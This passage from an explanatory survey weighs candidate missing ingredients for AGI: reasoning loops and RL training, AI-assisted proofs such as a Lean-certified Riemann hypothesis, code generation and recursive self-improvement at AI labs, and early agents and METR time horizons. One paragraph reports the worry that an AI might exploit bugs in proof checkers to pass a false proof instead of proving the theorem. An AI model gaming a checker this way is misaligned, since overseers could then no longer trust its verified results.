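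*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, by Meyerson and colleagues (2025), provides the clearest evidence that small errors were a large part of the problem. Their harness asked a language model for one move at a time, repeating each question until one answer led the others by a set number of votes. The system solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which took 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The researchers supplied the strategy and the division into single moves, so the result is little evidence of whether a model can find a plan. It does show that unreliable steps can cause failure on a long chain, and that a harness can correct this.

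### Whether training adds abilities

A second dispute is whether reinforcement learning does more than make a model's existing solutions more frequent. It might not, because a model can learn from a problem only if at least one of its attempts succeeds. Yue and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after reinforcement learning by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

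Suppose the original model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 2% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would have about a 99% chance of solving each one at least once, while the trained model could still solve only the first.

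Yue and colleagues found this kind of pattern across several models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion weights was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. They also read chains of thought for some of the hardest problems and found valid reasoning in the original models' successes, so lucky guesses don't explain the whole result. They concluded that the training methods of the time mostly narrowed a model's output to solutions it could already reach.

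Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at the chip company Nvidia thought that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. In *ProRL*, they trained a model of 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. To keep the model from settling on a few habits, they penalised it for moving too far from a reference copy and periodically replaced that copy with a newer one. The trained model nearly always succeeded on some tasks that the original model had failed in every attempt. The gains were largest where the original model had been weakest, and on some mathematics tests the earlier pattern of narrowing remained. Their starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought, so the experiment doesn't show how far reinforcement learning could have taken a model that had only learned to predict text.

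The two studies are compatible, since reinforcement learning can narrow a model's range under some conditions and widen it under others. The distinction between adding an ability and making an existing one more likely to appear also matters much less on long problems. Suppose a proof requires 100 correct choices in a row. A model that makes each choice correctly half the time will find the proof about once in 10³⁰ attempts, and one that makes each correctly 99% of the time will find it in about 37% of attempts. Training that turns the first model into the second only raises probabilities that were already substantial, but nobody would ever have seen the first model succeed.

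### The mathematics of 2026

By autumn 2026, results in research mathematics had challenged the claim that reasoning models break down on hard problems. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very difficult problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 in September 2026, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* by the technology outlet QbitAI (2026). The problems have definite answers that a program can check, so a model can score well without producing a full proof.

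In September, OpenAI announced that an internal model had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down by predicting infinite speeds when an outside force acts on the fluid. Scientific American reported that the company said it had certified the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by the same unreleased model. The Next Web (2026), in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, reported that many came with Lean proofs and that OpenAI warned of possible errors in the others, so the 722 manuscripts can't all be counted as established theorems.

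Another October result was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. Human experts had worked through the proof, and *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) contrasts this with other recent AI proofs.

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of exactly ½. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's AI model, had proved it. He posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, but no conventional paper. Three months earlier, Anthropic had announced that Claude had raised a lower bound in a related question about the zeros from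 41.6% to 67.2%. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* quoted the company as saying it did not expect those techniques to lead to a proof.

Alpöge and Claude worked together for about six weeks, with Alpöge steering the search. According to Hindustan Times's *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he began from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof uses a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. By his own account, Alpöge replaced it with a series of transformations, and Claude determined how many of them the proof needed. He credited Claude with the crucial steps and wrote that it "far outpaced me" near the end. In Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, the mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to a skilful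 jockey on a very fast horse.

The day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof. Mathlib is the shared library of mathematics written in Lean. They had confirmed four things:

- The statement of the hypothesis is correct. It comes from Mathlib, where specialists had already examined it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people reported success and obtained the same exported proof.
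- The code proves that statement and not some easier one. Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with Mathlib's version.
- The proof is valid. Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

Sutherland (2026) documented many of these checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The code contains 175,187 modules, and its five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so they rely on no extra assumptions. One of the five is the analogous statement for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function. Some of Sutherland's checks were still running when he last updated the page on 20 November.

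The checkers could have had bugs that let a false proof through. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in such programs during 2026, and that people worried an AI might exploit one instead of proving a theorem. Breitner had not seen an AI do this without being told to. He had also just written con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. It accepted Alpöge's code, so an undetected error now seems very unlikely.

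Mathematicians trust the proof far more than they understand it. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understood it yet, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. Alpöge admitted he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it outrageous to release a proof in those circumstances. Conrad had supervised the doctorate of Alessandro Masullo, who released his own unfinished proof, written without AI, on the same day.

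On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to shorten the code, producing a version of about 300,000 lines meant to be readable and a compact one of about 76,000. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked the compact version and found no errors. Rubinstein was also writing an account of the ideas for mathematicians, which had reached 265 pages and still had gaps. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) explains that the Clay Mathematics Institute awards its million-dollar prize only after a solution has appeared in an eligible publication, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it.

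These results make it hard to argue that current models can't carry out long, original reasoning. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes a March interview in which the mathematician Terence Tao said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. But the proof isn't a controlled test of a reasoning loop. An expert chose the direction, and Alpöge's note doesn't separate the contributions of Claude's chain of thought, its tools and repeated checking in Lean. A single success also doesn't show how many other problems the same methods failed to solve.

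### The reasoning loop and the four conditions

In 2022 the reasoning loop nearly met the first condition, that current systems lack the ingredient. Models could write out steps if a user prompted them, but they did so unreliably and seldom recovered from mistakes. Leading models now routinely produce long chains of thought, so the condition no longer holds. Someone could still argue that their loop isn't good enough, since they sometimes stop early or repeat themselves. That objection is about the loop's quality, and mathematical results in 2026 have made it much harder to defend as a general claim.

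The second condition, that AGI requires the ingredient, has strong support. People regularly solve problems that take many dependent steps, and the results on fixed-depth transformers suggest that no network can solve all such problems in a single pass. However, a written chain of thought is only one way to provide the extended computation that AGI needs.

The third condition is that adding the loop would complete AGI. Developers have since added it, and by the demanding definitions the result was not AGI. GPT-5 had a trained reasoning loop and still scored 57 out of 100 on the list that Hendrycks and colleagues drew up, with zero for long-term memory storage. The fourth condition is that nothing else is missing, and the same result shows that this was false of the loop in 2022. Under the definition that requires only generality, language models already qualified without the loop, so it couldn't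 have been the missing ingredient.

Supporters of the candidate could reply that the loop has not yet been fairly tested outside subjects where a program can check the answer. R1-Zero's training depends on such checks, and mathematics has unusually good ones. No program can score a wedding plan or a legal strategy as reliably. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. If better rewards for such tasks closed the gap, the loop would be closer to sufficient than it now appears. But the system would still have to retain what it learned from one task to the next, which longer reasoning within a single task doesn't by itself provide.

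## Code generation

There are three ideas about how code generation might lead to AGI, and people often confuse them, though each needs its own evidence. The first is that code might supply something that longer chains of thought lack. A model that reasons in sentences can get a sum wrong and build the rest of its answer on the mistake, while a computer running a program doesn't make this kind of mistake. The second is that a very good code-writing model could program an AGI. The forum participant who proposed code generation in 2022 meant this, but doubted that it explained anything. The third, which developers have proposed since, is that models develop more general skills by learning to program.

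### Programs as exact reasoning

Suppose a shop has 23 boxes of 48 pencils, sells 517 pencils and packs the rest in bags of 11. How many bags can it fill? With chain of thought, a model writes out the multiplication, the subtraction and the division, and could get any of them wrong. With program-aided reasoning, it writes a short program:

```
pencils = 23 * 48
left = pencils - 517
bags = left // 11
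```

The double slash means "divide and drop the remainder". The harness runs the program, which calculates that there were 1,104 pencils and that the 587 left fill 53 bags. The model still has to interpret the question, but it no longer has to do the arithmetic.

Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) introduced this method in *PAL*, short for program-aided language models. They tested Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, on the kind of school arithmetic problems that Wei and colleagues had given PaLM. Codex solved about 66% of the problems with written steps and 72% with programs. With much larger numbers in the problems, it solved less than a quarter with written steps and about 61% with programs. When Codex had to predict the output of its own programs instead of having a computer run them, its score on the original problems fell to about 23%. Most of the benefit therefore came from running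 the programs, and little from writing in the style of code.

A computer runs a program exactly, even if the model misread the question when writing it. If the model had left out the 517 pencils that the shop sold, the program would have returned an exact answer to a different question. Many questions also have no program that answers them, such as whether a joke will offend a particular friend. But exact checking is very powerful when people can state a problem formally, as with the Lean proofs of 2026.

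### Searching for programs

A model can also use a computer to test which of its ideas work. FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues at DeepMind presented in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), does this in a loop. A person first writes a scoring program and a simple starting program for the model to improve. FunSearch's harness puts a few of the best programs so far into the model's context window, and the model writes a new one based on them. A computer runs the new program and scores the result. The harness throws away programs that fail, stores the rest and repeats the process.

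One of the problems resembles the card game Set. Each of its 81 cards has four features with three possible values, and three cards form a set if, on every feature, they are all alike or all different. The largest layout with no set has 20 cards. Mathematicians ask how large such a layout can be in games with more features. For eight features, the largest known layout had 496 cards, and FunSearch found a program that builds one with 512.

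The model's weights did not change during the search, so any progress was in the growing store of programs. The model also didn't need to be right often, because the scoring program picked out the few good proposals. A search could involve around a million proposals, most of them useless.

DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar loop to much longer programs, using the company's Gemini models to make the proposals. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where a well-known method from 1969 needs 49. Google also used it on its own software, and Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* reports that it made a key part of Gemini 23% faster. DeepMind reported that this shortened Gemini's training by 1%, which implies that the part had taken up only about a twentieth of the training time.

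Both systems depend on a scoring program that runs quickly and is hard to game. Nobody has one for general intelligence. The tests behind the list of ten abilities come closest, but they are slow and rely partly on judgement, and a search could raise the score without improving the ability. Program search can therefore improve many components of an AI system, but engineers can't apply it directly to AGI.

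### Whether skill at code carries over

One argument for training on code is that tests provide easily obtained rewards for reinforcement learning. Another is that code has long chains of exact dependence. A variable set on line 10 may determine what happens on line 400, and a network has to keep track of it to predict such text well. If this ability were general, it should also help with legal contracts and travel plans.

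In *To Code, or Not To Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 2.8 billion weights on different mixtures of text and code. Adding code improved scores on natural-language reasoning by up to 8.2% and on world knowledge by up to 4.2%, compared with training on text alone. These are relative gains, so an 8.2% improvement would raise a score of 50 to about 54.

Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) found more mixed results in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* A larger share of code helped with mathematics and with tasks that have strictly structured answers, but it could make models worse at tasks that depend on grammar or on facts about the world. One likely reason is that when the amount of training data is fixed, adding code leaves less room for other text.

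Reinforcement learning raises the same question at a later stage of training. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained models on six kinds of problem. The models improved at mathematics, code and science even when the training problems came from another field, but they made substantial progress on logic puzzles, simulation and tables only when they trained on those. Mathematics, code and science are common in the text that models first learn from, so reinforcement learning on other problems may have brought out skill the models already had.

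Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, considers software engineering the most critical domain for AI because it is at the root of many other tasks. Search Engine Journal's *Google DeepMind Says Gemini Is Evolving From Chatbot To AI Agent* describes an interview in which he said that his team learned how to turn a model into an agent by working on coding, and that progress then became faster. But his team was pursuing several lines of research at once, so its experience doesn't show how much the work on coding contributed.

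Transfer to fiction seems weak. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, relayed an account from the journalist Kelsey Piper. She had praised Google's newest models for running experiments and picking out what was interesting in the results, but had found it very hard to get models to write detective stories. They did better when she asked them to predict the next scene of an existing book than when she asked them to write one. Dan Hendrycks, by contrast, thought that one of the same models was great at writing, a difference in taste that no program can settle.

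Code seems to be unusually good training material, with uneven benefits beyond programming. None of these experiments suggests that training on enough code would produce every other ability.

### A programmer that builds the AGI

The boldest claim for code is that models lack something else, and that a very good programmer will find it. The participant's 2022 complaint applies here, because the claim doesn't identify the missing ingredient. It could still be a correct prediction about how AGI will arrive, even if it is a poor explanation of what is missing.

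In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. People now usually call this process recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems improve their successors and each round aids the next. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that some people apply the term to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, and others only to one that has fully automated the process. AI has met the first definition for years but has not yet met the second.

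For code generation to lead to AGI in this way, four things have to be true. AI research has to consist mostly of writing and running code. Models have to be able to take over that work. The automated research has to find whatever current systems lack. And a shortage of computing power or good judgement must not stall it.

### How much of AI research is programming

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark divide the work of building a model into engineering and research. Engineering means writing code, running infrastructure and overseeing training. Research means choosing experiments, interpreting results and deciding what to try next. They argue that breakthroughs such as the transformer come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, a programmer could do most of the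 work.

One objection is that the rest of the work may limit the gains from faster programming. Suppose programming takes up 80% of a project, and choosing questions and interpreting results take up the other 20%. If AI makes the programming eight times as fast, the project takes 10% + 20% = 30% of the original time, which makes it about 3.3 times as fast. Even if the programming took no time, the project would be only five times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic ran into it when Claude began producing far more code and human review became the bottleneck.

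Favaro and Clark reply that a researcher who no longer writes code can steer many more projects. They think this would produce a compounding acceleration even if Claude never acquires good judgement about research. This is plausible where a project needs only an occasional decision from a person. It is less plausible if really good ideas are scarce, since a researcher with time for ten projects doesn't necessarily have ten good ideas.

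### How much of the programming AI already does

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before the company released its programming tool Claude Code in February 2025. The figure counts lines of production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The company's leaders had estimated 90% or more, but their estimates included scripts and experimental code. The typical engineer was merging eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, although Anthropic accepts that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because a line count measures only the quantity of code.

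Estimates of the productivity gain rely heavily on what employees believe. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, compared with what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, because earlier research by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had shown that programmers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

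In one objective test, Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The possible speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so a real training run is unlikely to become 52 times as fast. The comparison with people is more informative, and Mythos Preview was far ahead of them. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that developers' own reports also show low success rates on complex debugging.

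In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leading", AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

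Anthropic derived these figures from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledged the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. The word "leads" can also give the wrong impression, because a person still decides what the task is at AL4.

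### Whether automated research would find what is missing

In one experiment that Favaro and Clark describe, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured the gap between how well the weak supervisor performed alone and how well the strong model performed after training on correct answers. Two people closed 23% of that gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

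So the agents had something like FunSearch's scoring program to guide them. On a question without one, agents might complete all the engineering successfully and still produce a paper that experts would reject. The studies that Cunningham and colleagues review have mixed results. In *Can LLMs generate novel research ideas?* (2025), Si and colleagues found that AI-generated research ideas earned high ratings compared with human ones. In *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (2026), Trehan and Chopra examined four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses in both taste and execution.

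Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement directly. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a person had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the person had the better suggestion. Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% of the time in April 2026. On 127 other moments, when the person's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The models were becoming useful for catching mistakes, but they were still well short of a good researcher who was choosing well.

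The missing ingredient may also be especially hard for automated research to find. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. AI agents are best at improving what they can easily check, such as a program's speed or a benchmark score. They might keep getting better at this without discovering how a system could learn efficiently in an unfamiliar environment or acquire research taste. Improvement in narrow capabilities could then accelerate greatly without bringing AGI closer.

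Narrow progress could still lead to broader advances. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that is only trying to raise benchmark scores but discovers an algorithm that learns from little data and updates its own weights while in use. Nothing rules this out, and a company that can run thousands of experiments at once has more chances of a lucky find. But the company would have to recognise the discovery, which again requires a good test or good judgement.

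### Whether the loop sustains itself

Research can run short of resources even when it is finding the right things. Most AI experiments involve training models, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, while final training runs used only 10%. A programmer that generates ideas a hundred times as fast still has to wait for chips to run the experiments. Some algorithmic improvements also help mainly in very large models, so a developer needs more computing power for training to benefit from them. Data might run out too, although AI systems could help produce more.

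Cunningham and colleagues combine these considerations in a model of the feedback loop. Algorithmic efficiency is how little computing power a developer needs to train a model to a given level, so if efficiency triples, a third of the computing power is enough. Better efficiency produces more capable models, which increase research effort, which improves efficiency again. The process becomes self-sustaining if

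(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1.

Each term is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. The return to research is about 1, because efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. The researchers measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Past data put the last term at about 6.5, so a 1% gain in efficiency raises a model's index by about 0.065 points. The loop therefore sustains itself only if each extra point makes research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive.

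Nobody has measured well how much engineers' productivity rises with each point a model gains. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside Claude Code in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. If productivity has since risen fourfold, as Anthropic's employees estimated, the gain per point is about 9% (1.09^16 ≈ 4).

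At 9%, an initial 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of about 0.6%, then one of a little over 0.3%, and so on, for a total of about 2.4%. Above 15%, each gain would be larger than the one before. The estimate is very rough, and the employees' fourfold figure is probably too high, which would make the loop weaker than estimated. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and the return seems to be rising. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

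A loop below the threshold for sustaining itself can still more than double the effect of an improvement, so faster progress doesn't prove that the loop is self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. In that model, progress can be rapid without self-amplification. Self-amplification can also begin before anyone sees progress accelerate, and rising difficulty can end it.

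### What the companies' progress shows so far

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its pace had not undergone a sustained doubling. In November METR published the most detailed outside assessment so far. Its researchers had spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range for the true figure as 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

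Anthropic's earlier report on Claude Haiku 5.5 estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher partly because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the rate had hardly changed apart from one jump with Mythos. An estimate of 1.9, with an interval that extends well below 2, is also compatible with Anthropic's September finding.

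METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess, which it considered very uncertain, was that AI accounted for about 80% of it. Anthropic's researchers were mostly using AI as an assistant, and fully autonomous contributions were only beginning to matter. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but that the pace might increase further. In informal polls, employees said that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, and the gap between that figure and the doubling of overall progress is what Amdahl's law would predict.

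Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR also warned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify. It added that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. These reservations matter here because a purely narrow acceleration would also produce a doubling in easily checked skills.

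Google has been vaguer. At the end of November 2026, Kavukcuoglu, who had taken over from Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind in August, told the Financial Times that advances in recursive self-improvement had helped improve Gemini and speed up its releases. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* describes this as AI systems helping to develop future models, which is the loose sense of recursive self-improvement. According to Xataka, he also credited investments from six or seven months earlier and said there had been no sudden change. The interview confirms that a second leading company sees AI as a real contributor to its research, but Kavukcuoglu gave no figure for the size of the contribution, as unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) points out.

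### Is code the missing ingredient?

Models could not program reliably in 2022, but now they program well. AGI very likely requires some way to calculate exactly, and by most definitions it would have to be able to program, since people can. But programming skill has not made models AGI, at least by the demanding definitions. Models that could make training code run 52 times as fast still chose worse next steps than a researcher who was on the right track.

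Supporters can reply that the model isn't a good enough programmer yet. But matching an excellent human engineer wouldn't be enough in itself to complete AGI, because companies already employ thousands of excellent engineers and they haven't worked out how to build it. Such a model would add speed and numbers, which might be enough if the remaining work is mostly trial and error with cheap tests. If "good enough" means able to solve whatever problem remains, then building the programmer is as hard as building AGI.

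That version of the claim is also inconsistent with there being only one missing ingredient. If a programmer has to discover how to build an AGI, then current systems lack at least one thing besides the programmer, and possibly many. Anthropic says that humans are still the ones who choose which problems matter, decide which results to trust and recognise dead ends, and a better programmer would not necessarily be better at any of these.

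## Agency

In 2026, Claude wrote code for Anthropic's engineers, ran it, read the error messages and chose what to try next. Agency is pursuing a goal in this way, with each result affecting the next action. It was the first missing ingredient that the forum participant proposed in 2022. A model can explain why a program might be broken without agency, but getting the program to work usually requires it, because the choice of each step depends on what the previous one did.

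*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use that feedback to adapt how they act. The textbook describes an agentic language model as a model combined with a harness. Neither has much agency alone, since the model only produces text and the harness mostly carries out instructions.

A system can be an agent without having wants of its own. A chess program pursues checkmate and changes its plan after each of its opponent's moves, but its programmers chose the goal, and it may not want anything at all. In the same way, a system could do all of a person's work at somebody else's request.

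*Real AGI* defines autonomy as acting independently without close direction. An assistant that plans a whole trip and needs permission for each booking has agency but little autonomy. A script that backs up a computer every night may run for years without supervision, but it has no agency because it never chooses an action. Agency doesn't require a body, since a software agent can act by sending commands to other programs. Having a body isn't enough for agency either, since a factory arm that repeats one movement has none.

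### The 2022 case for autonomy

The fullest early case for agency as the missing ingredient appeared in a 2022 post on an AI forum, which called the ingredient autonomy but used the word broadly. Its author wrote that any AGI should be able to operate for months or years, remember particular events from long ago, and reinterpret them when new evidence arrives. If it learns that a war has ended, it should soon act accordingly in every context, without damaging the rest of its knowledge. It should keep its wider situation in mind while playing a video game, and stop playing if something more important comes up. It should also keep its goals when it moves into a room that looks very different.

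Models of 2022 did almost none of this, and the author thought nobody had seriously tried to make them do it. Developers trained a network to reproduce a fixed distribution of text or images, froze its weights and then sent it unrelated requests. GPT-3 kept nothing from one request to the next. The author thought calling this lack of autonomy a flaw was like a category mistake, because the design ruled autonomy out. Autonomy might need very different methods, in which case progress in prediction would not bring AGI closer. But very few researchers had worked on autonomy, so some simple tricks might be enough, as they had been for images and text.

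One commenter thought that building a truly intelligent model was the hard part and that adding autonomy would then be trivial. Chatbots of the time gave the wrong date because their weights were fixed, but a developer could correct this by supplying the date or having the chatbot read the news every morning.

There is a good argument that a model able to answer any question as well as an expert would need only a simple program to become an agent. A user could ask the model what to do next, do it, report the result and ask again, and together they would pursue a goal competently. The program would take the user's place. The difficulty is that the model would have to choose the next step well hundreds of times in a row, including after its own mistakes.

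Another commenter doubted that the listed properties belong together. A better memory might let GPT-3 write a coherent novel without making it more of an agent. Much of the list concerns retaining knowledge and skills over time, which is a separate candidate for the missing ingredient. A system could act competently for an afternoon without that ability.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that competition would favour agency. A system that only gives advice has to wait for a person to act on it, so a rival that acts on its own conclusions will be faster and cheaper. Agency can also improve the advice, because a system that chooses which document to open or which experiment to run gets better information than one that works with whatever it receives. These advantages explain why companies would add agency, though the argument is weaker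 where one wrong action costs more than many right ones earn. They don't imply that agency is the last missing ingredient.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, has a more basic objection to language models. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that predicting the next token isn't a real goal, because the prediction doesn't change the world. Without a goal, no action is better than any other, so a system can't learn from success. This is a fair description of the first stage of training, since the next word of a detective story is the same whatever the network predicts. It fits the second stage less well, because a model that earns a reward when its code passes the tests does have a goal. Once a model is in use, though, its weights stay fixed however its actions turn out, so Sutton's objection still applies.

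### The first agents

The simplest way to add agency is to let a model alternate between reasoning and acting. Yao, Zhao and colleagues introduced this method in *ReAct* (2022), and most later agents use some version of their loop. It works like a harness that runs a program's tests and returns the results, except that the model writes some brief reasoning before each action. A few worked examples in the context window show the model what to do, and the loop continues until the model finishes or reaches a limit.

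In a text game about household chores, PaLM completed up to 71% of the tasks with this loop. It completed at most 45% when it chose actions without writing out its reasoning, partly because it lost track of what it had already done. A failure characteristic of the loop was that the model kept repeating the same reasoning and action.

In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, Toran Bruce Richards published AutoGPT, a harness that was supposed to pursue almost any goal a user typed in. GPT-4 divided the goal into subtasks, searched the web, wrote files and produced further subtasks. AutoGPT became hugely popular, but users found that it often got stuck repeating steps and seldom finished anything substantial. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues tested it in *GAIA* (2023), a set of questions that require several steps of research. People answered 92% of the questions correctly,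 while AutoGPT, running on GPT-4, answered about 14% of the easiest ones and almost none of the harder ones.

Compounding errors explain much of this. An agent that is 99% reliable per step has only a 37% chance of finishing 100 steps without a mistake, and the early agents were probably much less reliable. At 95%, the chance of finishing 20 steps is 36%, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. At 90%, an agent would finish 100 steps about once in 38,000 attempts. People make mistakes too, but they notice many of them. If an agent with 99% reliability per step could catch and fix nine errors in ten, it would finish 100 steps about 90% of the time.

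Like other models trained mainly on finished documents, GPT-4 had little training in recovering from errors. Its mistakes also stayed in the context window, and because the model tends to continue patterns in its context, it could make similar mistakes again. The standard window held only about 8,000 tokens, so a harness had to shorten or discard the record of earlier steps, which the agent might then repeat. AutoGPT also had no reliable way to tell whether it had finished a subtask, because the same model did the work and judged it.

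### Training models to act

Developers then applied reinforcement learning to whole sequences of actions. For a programming task, they let the model edit files and run commands over many turns, then reward it if the final code passes its tests. An attempt in which the model makes a mistake and later corrects it gets the same reward as a flawless one, so the model can learn to recover from mistakes. OpenAI used reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks to train Deep Research, its web research agent of February 2025, and its programming agent Codex a few months later.

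This training probably wouldn't have worked with much weaker models, because they would almost never have produced a success to learn from. A model that gets each of 100 steps right 97% of the time would succeed in about 5% of attempts, and a group of eight attempts would include at least one success about a third of the time. Better predictors therefore made better agents possible, which partly supports the commenter who expected autonomy to follow from intelligence. But the training wasn't a trivial addition. In the discussion under *Real AGI*, one participant objected that agency is more than sequence prediction plus a few hacks, which is roughly what AutoGPT was.

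### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of progress in agents is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs for it, however long the model takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt tasks that a program can score. They have about five years of relevant experience on average.
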